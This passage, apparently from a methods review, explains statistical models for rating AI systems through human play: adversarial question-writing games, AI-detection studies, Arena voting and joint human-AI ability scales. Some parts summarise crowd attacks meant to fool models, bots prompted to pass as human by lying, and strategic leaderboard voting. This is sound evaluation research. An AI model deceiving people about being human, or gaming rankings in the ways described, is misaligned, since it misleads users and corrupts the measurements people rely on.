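In an appendix, the developers set out a model for the chance that a player's question exposes an error:

P = σ(αA − βD + τ(1 − t/T) − γF)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve from the Rasch model, so the expression in brackets is a log-odds. A is the player's ability and D the difficulty of the photograph, both between 0 and 1. The time taken to ask the question is t, and T is the limit of 120 seconds. F stands for fatigue and depends on the photograph's position j among the N photographs in the session:

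F = 1 − e^(−λ(j − 1)/N)

Fatigue is 0 on the first photograph and rises towards 1, and it rises faster when λ is larger. The weights α, β, τ and γ set how much each influence counts.

For example, let α be 4, β be 3, and τ, γ and λ all be 1. After 30 seconds, a player of ability 0.7 asks a question about the sixth of ten photographs, which has difficulty 0.5.

| Term | Calculation | Effect on log-odds |
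|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4 × 0.7 | +2.80 |
| Difficulty | 3 × 0.5 | −1.50 |
| Time | 1 × (1 − 30/120) | +0.75 |
| Fatigue | 1 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) | −0.39 |
| Total | | +1.66 |

Log-odds of 1.66 correspond to a chance of about 84%. If the player had taken 110 seconds, the chance would have been 73%. The directions of the time and fatigue effects are assumptions, and either could be reversed.

Yadav and colleagues planned to fit all of these quantities by maximum likelihood on the tainted photographs, then use them to pick out promising questions on the untainted ones. After that, they would raise or lower each player's ability according to the gap between observed and expected performance, as in Elo's system. They give no fitted values, and nobody appears to have published a fit since.

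### Why it does not yet measure the AI

The equation has no term for the AI, so D has to include the AI's strength. D measures how hard it is to catch this particular AI making a mistake on this photograph, which is different from the photograph's visual complexity. A crowded street may be difficult for the AI, which would make it easy for the hunter.

If the developers replaced the AI with a better one and the log-odds of every success fell by 0.5, refitting the model would give higher estimates of photograph difficulty or lower estimates of player skill. This mattered in practice because the developers planned to retrain the AI as the game went on. An untainted photograph joined the tainted pool once it had yielded more than ten useful questions and the AI had trained on them. Its estimated difficulty would then be an average over AIs of different strengths.

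Fitting the model to planted errors causes another problem. On a tainted photograph, whether the AI makes an error depends largely on its instruction and little on the player's question. The fitted ability would therefore mostly reflect how well a player notices planted errors and how often the game happened to plant them. Catching a natural error also requires thinking of a question the AI cannot answer, so some players may be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other.

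The untainted photographs would have no fitted difficulties. The developers suggest grouping similar images and assigning each image its group's difficulty, but the tainted pool began with pictures of one or two objects, which are a poor guide to the difficulty of a busier scene such as a street market.

As with the 2PL, the analyst has to choose a zero and a unit. With the weights in the example, raising every ability by 0.15 and every difficulty by 0.2 would not change any prediction. Keeping both scores between 0 and 1 limits such shifts but does not rule them out. A player who catches every planted error will end up at the upper limit of 1.

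The equation also doesn't use the content of the question. If one player asks two questions about the same photograph after the same number of seconds, the equation gives both the same chance of exposing an error, even if one is about the colour of a car and the other is about which way a half-hidden clock is pointing. The model can therefore help identify promising players and photographs, but not the better of these two questions.

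### One parameter for each version

The remedy is a connected design in which the same players hunt for errors in several versions of the AI, on the same photographs, and each version has a parameter of its own:

log-odds that the player finds an error = θ − b − s

Here θ is the player's skill, b is the photograph's contribution to the difficulty of finding errors, which is the same for every version, and s is the version's capability parameter. Setting s to 0 for version 1 fixes the zero point. If s is 0.8 for version 2, its errors are 0.8 logits harder for the same player to find on the same photograph.

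Players should not meet the same photograph twice, because they could reuse a question that worked the first time. The versions can swap photographs between two groups of players instead. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of photographs on which players found an error:

| Players | Photographs 1–5 | Photographs 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Version 1: 73% | Version 2: 43% |
| Group B | Version 2: 21% | Version 1: 27% |

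Group A did 1.3 logits worse against version 2 than against version 1, but it met version 2 on the second set of photographs, which may have been harder. Group B met version 2 on the first set and did only 0.3 logits worse against it. Any difference between the sets adds to one gap and subtracts the same amount from the other, so it cancels in the average of 0.8 logits. Group A's greater skill doesn't affect the average, because each gap compares a group with itself. In practice the analyst would fit the model to individual players and photographs, since skill also varies within each group. Both versions should also be in use over the same period, and players should meet them in random order.

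Each photograph should count as one result, namely whether the player found an error within the time limit. In the game, "Wrong" ends the photograph, so its questions are nearly always a run of failures followed by at most one success, and each question builds on the last. The result also depends on how many questions the player has time to ask. A player with a 30% chance per question will find an error on 51% of photographs with two questions and on 76% with four, if the questions are independent. A version that answers slowly leaves time for fewer questions, so it will look stronger than it is.

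Someone also has to confirm the errors, because if the outcome is only the player's flag, a version whose errors are harder to spot gets the same credit as one that makes fewer errors. Independent checkers can determine whether flagged answers were wrong, and they can check a sample of the answers marked "Correct" to estimate how many errors the players missed.

Using a single s for each version also assumes that a version's advantage is the same for every type of photograph. If version 2 reads signs much better but counts worse, s is an average that depends on how many photographs contain signs. In that case, the analyst can estimate a separate s for each type of photograph.

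### Experiments that come close

Two earlier studies of reading comprehension used parts of this design. In both, crowd workers read a passage, wrote questions meant to defeat an AI, and marked the correct answers in the text. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used three increasingly strong language models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%, which ranks the models in the same order as their scores on a standard test.

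On the log-odds scale, RoBERTa was 0.62 logits harder to beat than BiDAF. When three other people tried the questions, at least one gave the expected answer to 88% of those written against BiDAF and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. If the same shares apply to all the winning questions, counting only those that someone answered as expected lowers the players' success rates to 52% and 36%, and the gap hardly changes, at 0.65 logits. However, the three models were used in separate experiments, and the analysis had no term for player skill, so a change in who took part could have widened or narrowed the gap.

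Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, dealt with this by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no AI involved. All three used the same 10,000 passages and wrote five questions for each passage they saw. Workers facing an AI earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so unlike players of the photograph game, they had a direct reason to write hard questions.

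The researchers were studying training data and did not estimate the two AIs' capability, but their datasets contain about 13,600 questions that fooled BERT and 17,500 that fooled ELECTRA, out of roughly 50,000 written against each. If these counts include every success, ELECTRA was about 0.36 logits easier to fool, even though it had scored slightly higher than BERT on an ordinary test. The passages cannot explain this difference, and because writers were assigned at random, the two groups are less likely to have differed in skill. With about 250 writers per group and a spread in skill of 1 logit, chance would typically shift the comparison by about 0.09 logits, or by more if a few prolific workers wrote most of the questions.

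A model with a skill parameter for each worker and a difficulty parameter for each passage would account for those prolific workers. But each worker faced only one AI, so the comparison would still depend on random assignment to balance the groups. No published study appears to have had the same players attack several versions of an AI and then fitted a parameter to each version.

### Dynabench's error rate

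The simplest alternative is to count the AI's confirmed errors. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform of the same name, where people wrote examples to fool an AI and other people checked the apparent successes. Its *validated model error rate* is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of examples written. In early figures, the rate was 33% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 34% for answering questions about a passage, 35% for recognising a text's sentiment and 44% for detecting hate speech.

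Checking removes the false flags that affect the photograph game, but the rate still depends on who is trying to fool the AI. For the hate-speech task, the researchers hired and trained analysts because the subject was complex, while other tasks relied largely on crowd workers. The gap between 44% and 33% is about 0.45 logits, and a moderate difference in the writers' skill could produce all of it. Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across tasks, because the interfaces and the AIs differed. They also expected expert linguists to fool the AIs far more often than crowd workers, whose confirmed success rate had dropped below one in ten in the later rounds of an earlier project.

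Comparisons within one task are safer. The hate-speech AI's error rate fell over four rounds as the researchers retrained it, even though its attackers were gaining experience and their entries were becoming harder for AIs. This is reasonable evidence that the AI got better at resisting this small pool of attackers. The drop does not show how much better, because the error rate would have fallen further if the attackers had not also improved.

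Developers often reuse successful attacks as a test, which biases the results against the AI that was attacked. Kaushik and colleagues compared two AIs trained on the same material, BERT and RoBERTa. On the questions that had fooled BERT, BERT necessarily scored 0%, while RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 7.3%. On a random selection of the same workers' questions, including those that hadn't fooled BERT, BERT scored 29.6% and RoBERTa 28.6%. The two AIs were nearly equal in strength, and the selection alone made BERT look worse. The photograph game's test questions have the same bias. The AI that players had attacked scored 0.147 on them before retraining and the larger GPT-4V scored 0.637, but part of that gap exists because the questions were chosen for the smaller AI's apparent failures.

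### AdvScore

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, went beyond counting. They wanted to know whether questions written to defeat AIs remain harder for AIs than for people. Both people and ten AIs answered the questions, and the researchers fitted a 2PL model to all the answers together, so every respondent received an ability on one scale. They then calculated a score for each question:

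AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability)

The *margin* is the predicted chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the predicted chance that a skilled AI does. A skilled person or AI is one with the average ability of the respondents above their own group's mean. The *disagreement* is the spread of predicted chances among the best people, and is meant to penalize ambiguous questions. The *discriminability* is higher for questions that separate strong respondents from weak ones. It is defined using an integral over all abilities, which for the 2PL equals the discrimination a, so discriminability equals 1 − e^(−a).

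A dataset's score is the average over its questions. The researchers compared their own trivia questions, AdvQA, with three older sets:

| Dataset | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

A negative score means the AIs did better than the people. Sung and colleagues also traced the scores from 2020 to 2024 by adding AIs in order of release. TrickMe began as the most adversarial set, but its score fell sharply. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 on, and AdvQA's score fell least. Because the questions stayed the same, this trend is much better evidence of AI progress than a falling error rate in a live game, where the attackers also change.

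Comparing the datasets with each other is riskier. Eight teams of trivia experts and 165 crowd workers answered AdvQA, whereas only crowd workers answered Bamboogle. A "skilled person" is therefore a stronger opponent on AdvQA than on Bamboogle, which may explain part of the difference in margins.

The penalty for ambiguity does not work as intended. When a question is so ambiguous that skill makes no difference, its discrimination is close to 0, and the 2PL predicts the same 50% chance for every expert. The disagreement is then also close to 0, so the question gets almost no penalty. A clear question that separates good experts from excellent ones gets a larger penalty. In the table, the two sets that discriminate least also have the least disagreement, which fits this pattern. Ambiguous questions still lose most of the bonus for discriminability.

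A more serious limitation of the margin is that the dataset as a whole determines the sign of every question's score. The model gives each respondent a single ability and every question a positive discrimination, so it predicts that whichever group has the higher ability, the skilled people or the skilled AIs, will do better on every question. In AdvQA, every question's score was positive.

One Bamboogle question asked for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People answered it correctly 45% of the time and AIs 17%, yet its AdvScore was −0.365. The negative score probably reflects a poor model fit, because the model could not represent a question on which people do better than their overall ability suggests. The researchers instead present it as a case where raw success rates mislead.

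Letting questions have separate difficulties for people and AIs would remove this restriction, as long as some questions keep a common difficulty to link the two scales. But each question's difficulty for AIs would be estimated from about ten answers, with a standard error of at least 0.6 logits. Such a model could show that a category of questions favours people, but could rarely show this for a single question.

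## Players who judge what an AI has made

When players judge whether an image, a text or a chat partner is human or AI, the AI's capability parameter is part of the difficulty of the items it makes.

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which players chatted anonymously for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. In its first month, more than 1.5 million people made over 10 million guesses. The bots ran on GPT-4, Jurassic-2 and a model from Cohere, and the developers gave them invented personalities, spelling mistakes and typing delays. Players guessed right in 68% of games, recognising 73% of the people and 60% of the bots.

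The 60% depends both on how well the bots of 2023 imitated people and on how readily players answered "bot". Someone who always answers "bot" will catch every bot without any skill.

### Skill and the habit of answering "AI"

*Signal detection theory* separates skill from habit by using two rates. The hit rate H is the share of AI items that a player calls "AI", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of human items that the player calls "AI". From these come the sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") and the criterion c:

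d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A player who says "AI" equally often for both kinds of item has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the player leans towards saying "AI".

| | AI images called "AI" | Real images called "AI" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
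| Player B | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

Both players catch 80% of the AI images, but player B also calls most real images "AI". The two players would get the same score in a game that contained only AI images.

An IRT model can make the same distinction by giving each player a habit h as well as a skill θ:

log-odds of being right about an AI item = θ − b + h

log-odds of being right about a human item = θ − b − h

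If every image has difficulty 0, player A has a skill of 1.39 and no habit, while player B has a skill of 0.49 and a habit of 0.90. The habit distorts a comparison of two AIs if suspicious players judge one AI's images and trusting players judge the other's, but it cancels out if the same players judge both.

In Jannai and colleagues' game, players labelled 60% of bots and 27% of people "bot". Pooling all the guesses gives a d′ of 0.87 and a slight bias towards answering "human". The d′ is low partly because many of the human players pretended to be bots. Each person mistaken for a bot adds a false alarm, which lowers d′ and makes the bots seem better at imitating people.

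Accuracy also depends on the mix of items. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyses Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz, which shows 15 images per game. Over eight days in August 2024, about 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgments. The AI images came from then-recent generators, such as DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, and from an older type of face generator. Players were right 62% of the time, which the researchers describe as slightly better than flipping a coin. But about 68% of the images shown were AI-generated, so a player who always answered "AI" would have beaten the average player. Players were right about 63% of the AI images and roughly 60% of the real ones, which gives a pooled d′ of about 0.6.

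In short sessions, some players have a hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0%, which makes d′ infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI items, and to do the same for false alarms and human items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction. With ten items of each kind, it gives a perfect player a d′ of 3.38.

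That ceiling matters when sessions differ in length. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge portraits that people had judged earlier. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but called 23% of the real photographs "AI". Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%, almost the same as the 88.5% of people in their twenties, but its d′ was 3.41 and theirs averaged 2.33. Each person saw only 20 portraits, so even a perfect session would have ranked below the model. Pooling the young adults' answers removes the ceiling and gives a d′ of 2.41, although pooling people with different answering habits also tends to lower d′. The model is probably more sensitive than the average young adult, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

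### Generator, content and remainder

A basic IRT model gives each image a difficulty without saying where the difficulty comes from. An *explanatory* IRT model splits it into parts:

b = g + k + e

The *generator effect* g is the same for all images from one AI and serves as that AI's capability parameter. The *content effect* k is the same for all images of one type, such as landscapes. The remainder e is specific to each image and can come from, for example, a reflection that was drawn wrong.

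An image's content can greatly affect how often players judge it correctly. Players of Microsoft's quiz were best at judging pictures of people and worst at landscapes. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one test group spotted 58% of AI images of everyday scenes, and another spotted 40% of AI images of what the researchers call special scenes. Both groups were right about roughly 80% of real photographs, so a difference in skill or habit probably doesn't explain the gap of 0.76 logits. A generator that supplied only special scenes would seem that much more capable than an identical one that supplied only everyday scenes.

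The same study gives a reason not to rely on what players say about their habits. In the special-scenes group, 89% said they lean towards "AI" when they cannot decide, but as a group they leaned towards "real", giving that answer for 60% of the AI images.

The cleanest way to remove the content effect is to have each generator make the same pictures. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 each recreate 70 real portraits in July 2025. Over the following months, 1,664 people each judged ten real portraits and five from each generator. People on phones spotted 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits, a gap of 0.65 logits. On computers the gap was 0.81 logits. The subjects of the portraits and the players' skill can't explain these gaps, because both were the same for the two generators. However, each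 AI wrote its own prompt from the original photograph, so the generator effect also includes its skill at describing a face.

Older players did worse. On phones, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points per year of age for ChatGPT-4o and 0.48 for Imagen 3, and Kim and Kim conclude that age matters more for ChatGPT-4o's portraits. But on the log-odds scale, both declines are about 0.047 logits per year at each generator's average accuracy. The percentage-point declines differ because Imagen 3's portraits were easier, and the same change in log-odds changes accuracy less near 100%. A single generator effect may therefore describe the gap between the generators reasonably well at every age.

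### Five images from each generator

The remainder e is a problem when each generator contributes only a few images. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 images of landscapes, buildings and interiors in April 2025. Half were real photographs, and the other half came from five openly available generators, with five images from each. Across all 50 images, participants were right 63.7% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives this as the detection rate for AI images. The rate was about 68% for the AI images and 59% for the photographs.

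Participants called 87% of the images from the generator Kolors "AI", compared with 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev and 41% of the real photographs. FLUX.1-dev's images therefore looked more real to them than the photographs did.

Each generator's rate rests on 520 judgments. Treating them as independent gives a gap of 2.8 logits between Kolors and FLUX.1-dev, with a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 3.1. That interval is too narrow, because 104 people judging the same image mostly provide repeated information. Högemann and colleagues found that 24% of the variation in correctness lay between images and less than 1% between participants. By their calculation, the 5,200 judgments carried only as much information as about 197 independent ones.

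They therefore fitted a hierarchical model that treats both the participants and the images as random samples. The estimated gap between the two generators became 3.0 logits, with an interval from roughly 1.8 to 4.6. This interval is much wider than the earlier one because it applies to the images the two generators would produce in general, rather than to these ten images alone. FLUX.1-dev's images were reliably harder to spot than those of three other generators. Its lead over the fourth, Playground v2.5, was uncertain after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the study could not rank the remaining generators.

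Even the wide interval is valid only if the images are a fair sample. Högemann and colleagues selected the 25 AI images from a larger set, so FLUX.1-dev's result may partly reflect which five they picked. Microsoft's quiz had about 700 AI images, enough for a fairly precise comparison, but the researchers deliberately mixed easy and hard images in proportions that varied between generators. They warn that their error rates cannot be used to rank the generators.

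A 2PL model can also fail when participants barely differ in skill. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) fitted one to people's judgments of human and AI music and found an average discrimination of only 0.016 for randomly paired pieces. At that discrimination, an item that average players get right 60% of the time would need a difficulty of −25. The researchers switched to mixed models, which do not need a separate discrimination for each item.

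### Texts and chat partners since GPT-4

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared text from two generations of OpenAI's models. People and AIs answered questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. Judges then saw one human and one AI answer to the same story and had to identify either the AI's or the human's. Pairing the answers holds the content fixed and stops a general habit of answering "AI" from affecting the result.

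| Task for human judges | d′ with GPT-4 | d′ with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Pick the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

GPT-5's answers were harder to tell from a person's than GPT-4's were, but the two models appeared in separate series of experiments, so a change in the judges could account for part of the difference. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. GPT-5 as a judge also did far better than people, with a d′ of about 2. The generator effect therefore measures how hard it is for a particular group of judges to tell an AI's work from a person's, and those judges may miss cues that a trained person or another AI would use.

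Live conversations give less consistent results. In the Finnish-language test of *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers count this as a pass for the language model, but with only 33 definite verdicts, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested speech, human judges were right 73% of the time and the best AI judge 63%.

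Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers instruct the AI. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the psychologist Cameron Jones calls it "relatively easy" to prompt models into being indistinguishable from people, and describes the Turing test as "a game about lying". The capability parameter in such a game describes the model together with its prompt and the game's format. Format matters because a longer chat gives the judge more evidence, and an experiment at Northwestern University found that people are less accurate when they see an image only briefly.

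### Votes between two answers

On voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a request and compare answers from two AIs without knowing which AIs wrote them. The Bradley–Terry model treats each vote as a game between the two AIs. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Arena fits this model to all votes at once and uses Elo only as the scale for presenting scores. An AI with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them.

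The basic model treats all voters alike. Suppose careful voters prefer A to B 73% of the time, a gap of 1 logit. If half the voters click at random, A's share falls to 62% and the estimated gap shrinks to 0.47 logits. Careless voting that affects all AIs equally shrinks every gap but leaves the order unchanged. But if a new model arrives at the same time as many careless voters, it will look closer to its rivals than it is.

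Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter a reliability r, which works like the discrimination in the 2PL:

log-odds that the voter prefers A = r × (A's score − B's score)

With a gap of 1 logit, a voter with r = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, one with r = 0.2 chooses A 55% of the time, and one with r = −1 usually chooses B. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a 2013 crowdsourcing model, older than AI leaderboards, that estimated the quality of items and the reliability of raters together.

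If every score and every reliability in the equation changes sign, the predictions stay the same but the ranking reverses. Liu and colleagues prevent this by making the reliabilities add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are sensible. Without this constraint, five runs from different starting points produced one ranking twice and its reverse three times.

In simulations that corrupted some voters' choices, the method gave nearly all of those voters a negative reliability. On real Chatbot Arena votes from April to June 2023, it improved predictions only slightly, from an AUC of 0.749 with ordinary Elo to 0.758 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). To estimate reliability, Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 of about 33,000 votes. Partial pooling would let an analyst keep the rest.

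Reliability here means agreement with the overall ranking, so a specialist who notices factual errors that most voters miss may receive a low r. A cheat may also receive a high r if most of their votes agree with the ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* mentions attackers who recognise a particular model's answers and vote strategically only when that model appears. If they vote sensibly the rest of the time, their average reliability will look normal.

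Voters can also disagree because they want different things. If half of them choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time, the AIs tie, although hardly anyone finds them equal. A different mix of voters would then change the ranking. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that a single score per model does not fully explain Arena's votes, because the outcome also depends on how similar the two answers are.

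### Adjusting for style

People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added style to the model:

log-odds that A wins = A's score − B's score + γ × (difference in style)

The weight γ measures how much voters favour a feature of style. The first version used answer length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* includes the time an answer takes to load. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style-adjusted scores have been Arena's default since May 2025.

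Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, a lead of 0.58 logits, and A's longer answers account for 0.40 logits of that lead. The adjusted lead is 0.18 logits, or about 30 points, and A would win an estimated 54% of votes if the two answers had the same style.

Whether to adjust for style, such as answer length, depends on the question. The AI determines how long its answers are, so length is a *mediator*, a step through which the AI affects the vote, rather than an outside influence like a careless voter. An analyst predicting which AI visitors will choose should not adjust for style. Adjusting makes sense when asking how voters would judge the content alone, but it can remove too much. An answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other one left out, and the model will then attribute some of the effect of that better content to length.

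Neither version of the score measures correctness directly. Many people ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they may not notice errors when they vote. A voter may choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, and the answer people prefer is not always the one that helps them most. The scores are also only relative. If every AI on the site became twice as accurate, voters would still have to choose between two answers, and the average score would not change.

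## Humans and AIs as players on one scale

If an AI answers the same questions or plays the same opponents as humans do, it can be rated against humans as well as other AIs. Its capability parameter is then an ability θ, and what a θ of 1.2 means in human terms depends on how the analyst built the scale.

| Procedure | What zero means | What one unit means |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate the items on people, then score the AI | The average person in the calibration group | One standard deviation of ability in that group |
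| Fit people and AIs together | The average of whatever the analyst centred: all respondents, one group or the items | The spread of the chosen group, or 1 logit |
| Calibrate on AIs, then tie difficulty to a human quantity | A value of that quantity, such as a task that takes people ten minutes | A fixed multiple of it, such as 2.26 times as long |

### Calibrating on people first

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) used the first procedure well before today's language models. Respondents read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers chose 90 easier sentence pairs, on which five earlier annotators had all agreed, and 90 harder ones, on which only four of the five had agreed. About 1,000 American crowd workers answered each set. The researchers fitted a separate scale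 for each relation and dropped items that fitted badly or barely separated strong workers from weak ones, leaving 124. They then held the item parameters fixed and estimated the ability of one AI, a neural network of a type common at the time.

| Items | AI's accuracy | θ | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, easier set | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45 |
| Contradicts, easier set | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94 |
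| Contradicts, harder set | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96 |
| Neither, easier set | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66 |
| Neither, harder set | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67 |

The network was most accurate on items that people also found easy, so its ability there was only average. On contradictions, its accuracy was nine points lower on the harder set, while its ability stayed about the same. The accuracy figures come from a larger pool of sentence pairs than the abilities do, so the two columns do not cover exactly the same items.

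The 45th percentile is a rough figure because every retained item in that row had a difficulty below −1.9. On an item with difficulty −2.5 and discrimination 1.5, an average worker succeeds 98% of the time and a worker one standard deviation better succeeds 99.5% of the time. Such items hardly distinguish the two workers, so one slip by the AI can change its percentile a lot.

With this procedure, scoring a new AI never changes the scale. But the scale covers only the part of the task on which people's answers fit the model. Lalor and colleagues could not fit a usable model to the harder "follows" items, so they dropped all of them, and the scale does not measure the AI's ability on those items.

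### Fitting people and AIs together

In a joint fit, the zero point of the ability scale can move when the mix of respondents changes. Suppose 100 people have an average ability of 0 on a scale centred on the mean of all respondents. If the analyst adds 100 AIs that are 2 logits weaker on average and recentres the scale, the people's average rises to 1 even though they haven't improved. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, avoid this by fixing the mean of a chosen reference group at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. If that group is the human players, θ can be interpreted much as in the first procedure. The item difficulties are still estimated from everyone's answers, so they mostly reflect whichever group gave the most answers.

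In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) fitted one model to more than 300,000 responses from 155 human quiz players and about 70 AI systems. The questions came from Quizbowl, in which each question has about five clues that get steadily easier, and players can answer before hearing them all. The researchers made several items from each question: the first clue alone, the first two clues, and so on.

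To allow for people being better at some kinds of question and AIs at others, the researchers' model, called CAIMIRA, gives each respondent five skills instead of one ability:

log-odds of success = r₁(s₁ − d₁) + r₂(s₂ − d₂) + … + r₅(s₅ − d₅)

Here s is the respondent's skill on each dimension and d is the question's difficulty on it. The relevance r is the share of the question that depends on that dimension, and the five shares add up to 1. The difficulties average zero on each dimension, so a respondent with a skill of 0 has an even chance on a question of average difficulty that depends on that dimension alone.

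An invented two-dimensional example shows how the order can reverse. A person has skills of 2 and 0, an AI has skills of 0.5 and 2, and both questions have difficulties of 1 and 0.

| Question | Person's chance | AI's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% first dimension, 20% second | 69% | 50% |
| 20% first dimension, 80% second | 55% | 82% |

CAIMIRA predicts each question's relevance and difficulty from its text, so it can estimate both for questions nobody has answered yet. The researchers looked at which questions depended on each of the five dimensions, then named the dimensions accordingly. People did best on "abductive recall", where a question describes something indirectly and avoids names that would reveal the answer. The larger language models of 2024 often beat people on questions about historical events, which state more clearly what is missing.

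Most of the human respondents in this fit were groups of players. Since most players had answered only a few dozen questions, the researchers combined players of similar skill into groups of 5, 10 or 15 and settled disagreements by majority vote. Together with five individual players, there were 20 human respondents. A group's skill is not the skill of a typical member. The AI systems outnumbered the human respondents by more than three to one, so a question's difficulty mainly reflects how hard AIs found it. Some of these systems were search tools, which were scored on an easier test than naming the answer, since they got a point if it appeared anywhere in the documents they retrieved.

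Gor and colleagues also filled in results for clues after which players had not answered. They counted a player who answered correctly after the third clue as correct after the fourth and fifth, and a player who answered wrongly after the third as wrong after the first and second. These assumptions are plausible, but they turn one answer into several results and make the data look more informative than they are.

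It may also overstate people's ability on the hardest items. A player who waits for the fourth clue and then answers correctly leaves no result for the first three clues, though the wait suggests the player did not know the answer yet. The hardest abductive questions, on which people had a marked advantage, mostly had a single clue, so part of that advantage may come from these unrecorded failures. A bias in the other direction is also possible, because the questions have been public since 2011 and the AIs may have seen them in training.

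*AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) applied a joint fit to 9,690 questions about audio clips, such as which film a piece of music comes from. It compared 18 AI models released by 2025 with people from online quiz communities.

| Respondents | Accuracy, open answers | θ | Accuracy, multiple choice | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 32.1% | 0.05 | 60.2% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 17.0% | −1.66 | 39.2% | −1.40 |
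| Models, average | 8.9% | −2.91 | 15.7% | −2.45 |

The people's advantage appears in every column, but its size is less certain. The researchers collected 1,517 human answers, so at most 16% of the questions can have one. Difficulty estimates for the other questions must rely on the AI models' answers alone. The researchers also sorted the questions into categories so that people could answer in areas they knew. A music fan who answers only music questions will look stronger than they would on the whole set, and a statistical model with one ability per respondent cannot correct for that.

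On the multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 15.7%, below the 25% expected from random choice among four options. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to plausible wrong options, but those alone could hardly explain why models scored 1.3% when they saw the question and options without the audio. The models may often have failed to pick an option at all. If so, their θ reflects both how well they understand audio and how often they give unusable answers.

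The way researchers record answers can also change an AI's estimated ability. Takayama and Shimizu had results for 22 language models from two sources that used the same exam questions. One source recorded whether the model's answer was right, and the other recorded the probability the model gave to the right option. The right-or-wrong records tended to produce higher ability estimates for the same models. People's answers are usually recorded only as right or wrong, so an AI compared with people should be scored the same way.

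### When the AI breaks the rules

An AI can lose a two-player game by being outplayed or by forfeiting, and an ordinary rating would treat both losses alike. In *ChessArena* (2025), the language model GPT-4.1 lost 38 blitz games when it played without a list of legal moves. Four of those losses were checkmates and 34 were forfeits. When it was given the list, 32 of its 44 losses were checkmates.

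*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separates the two. It uses about 38,000 matches in 30 two-player games, with 57 models and some human players. The matches come from *TextArena* (2025), a collection of text games in which models play each other and people. One part of the statistical model predicts whether a match ends early, for example through a timeout or repeated invalid moves. The other predicts a win, draw or loss in matches that end properly. Without draws, and if the opponent never breaks the rules, the two parts combine like this:

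chance of winning = chance of finishing properly × chance of winning a finished game

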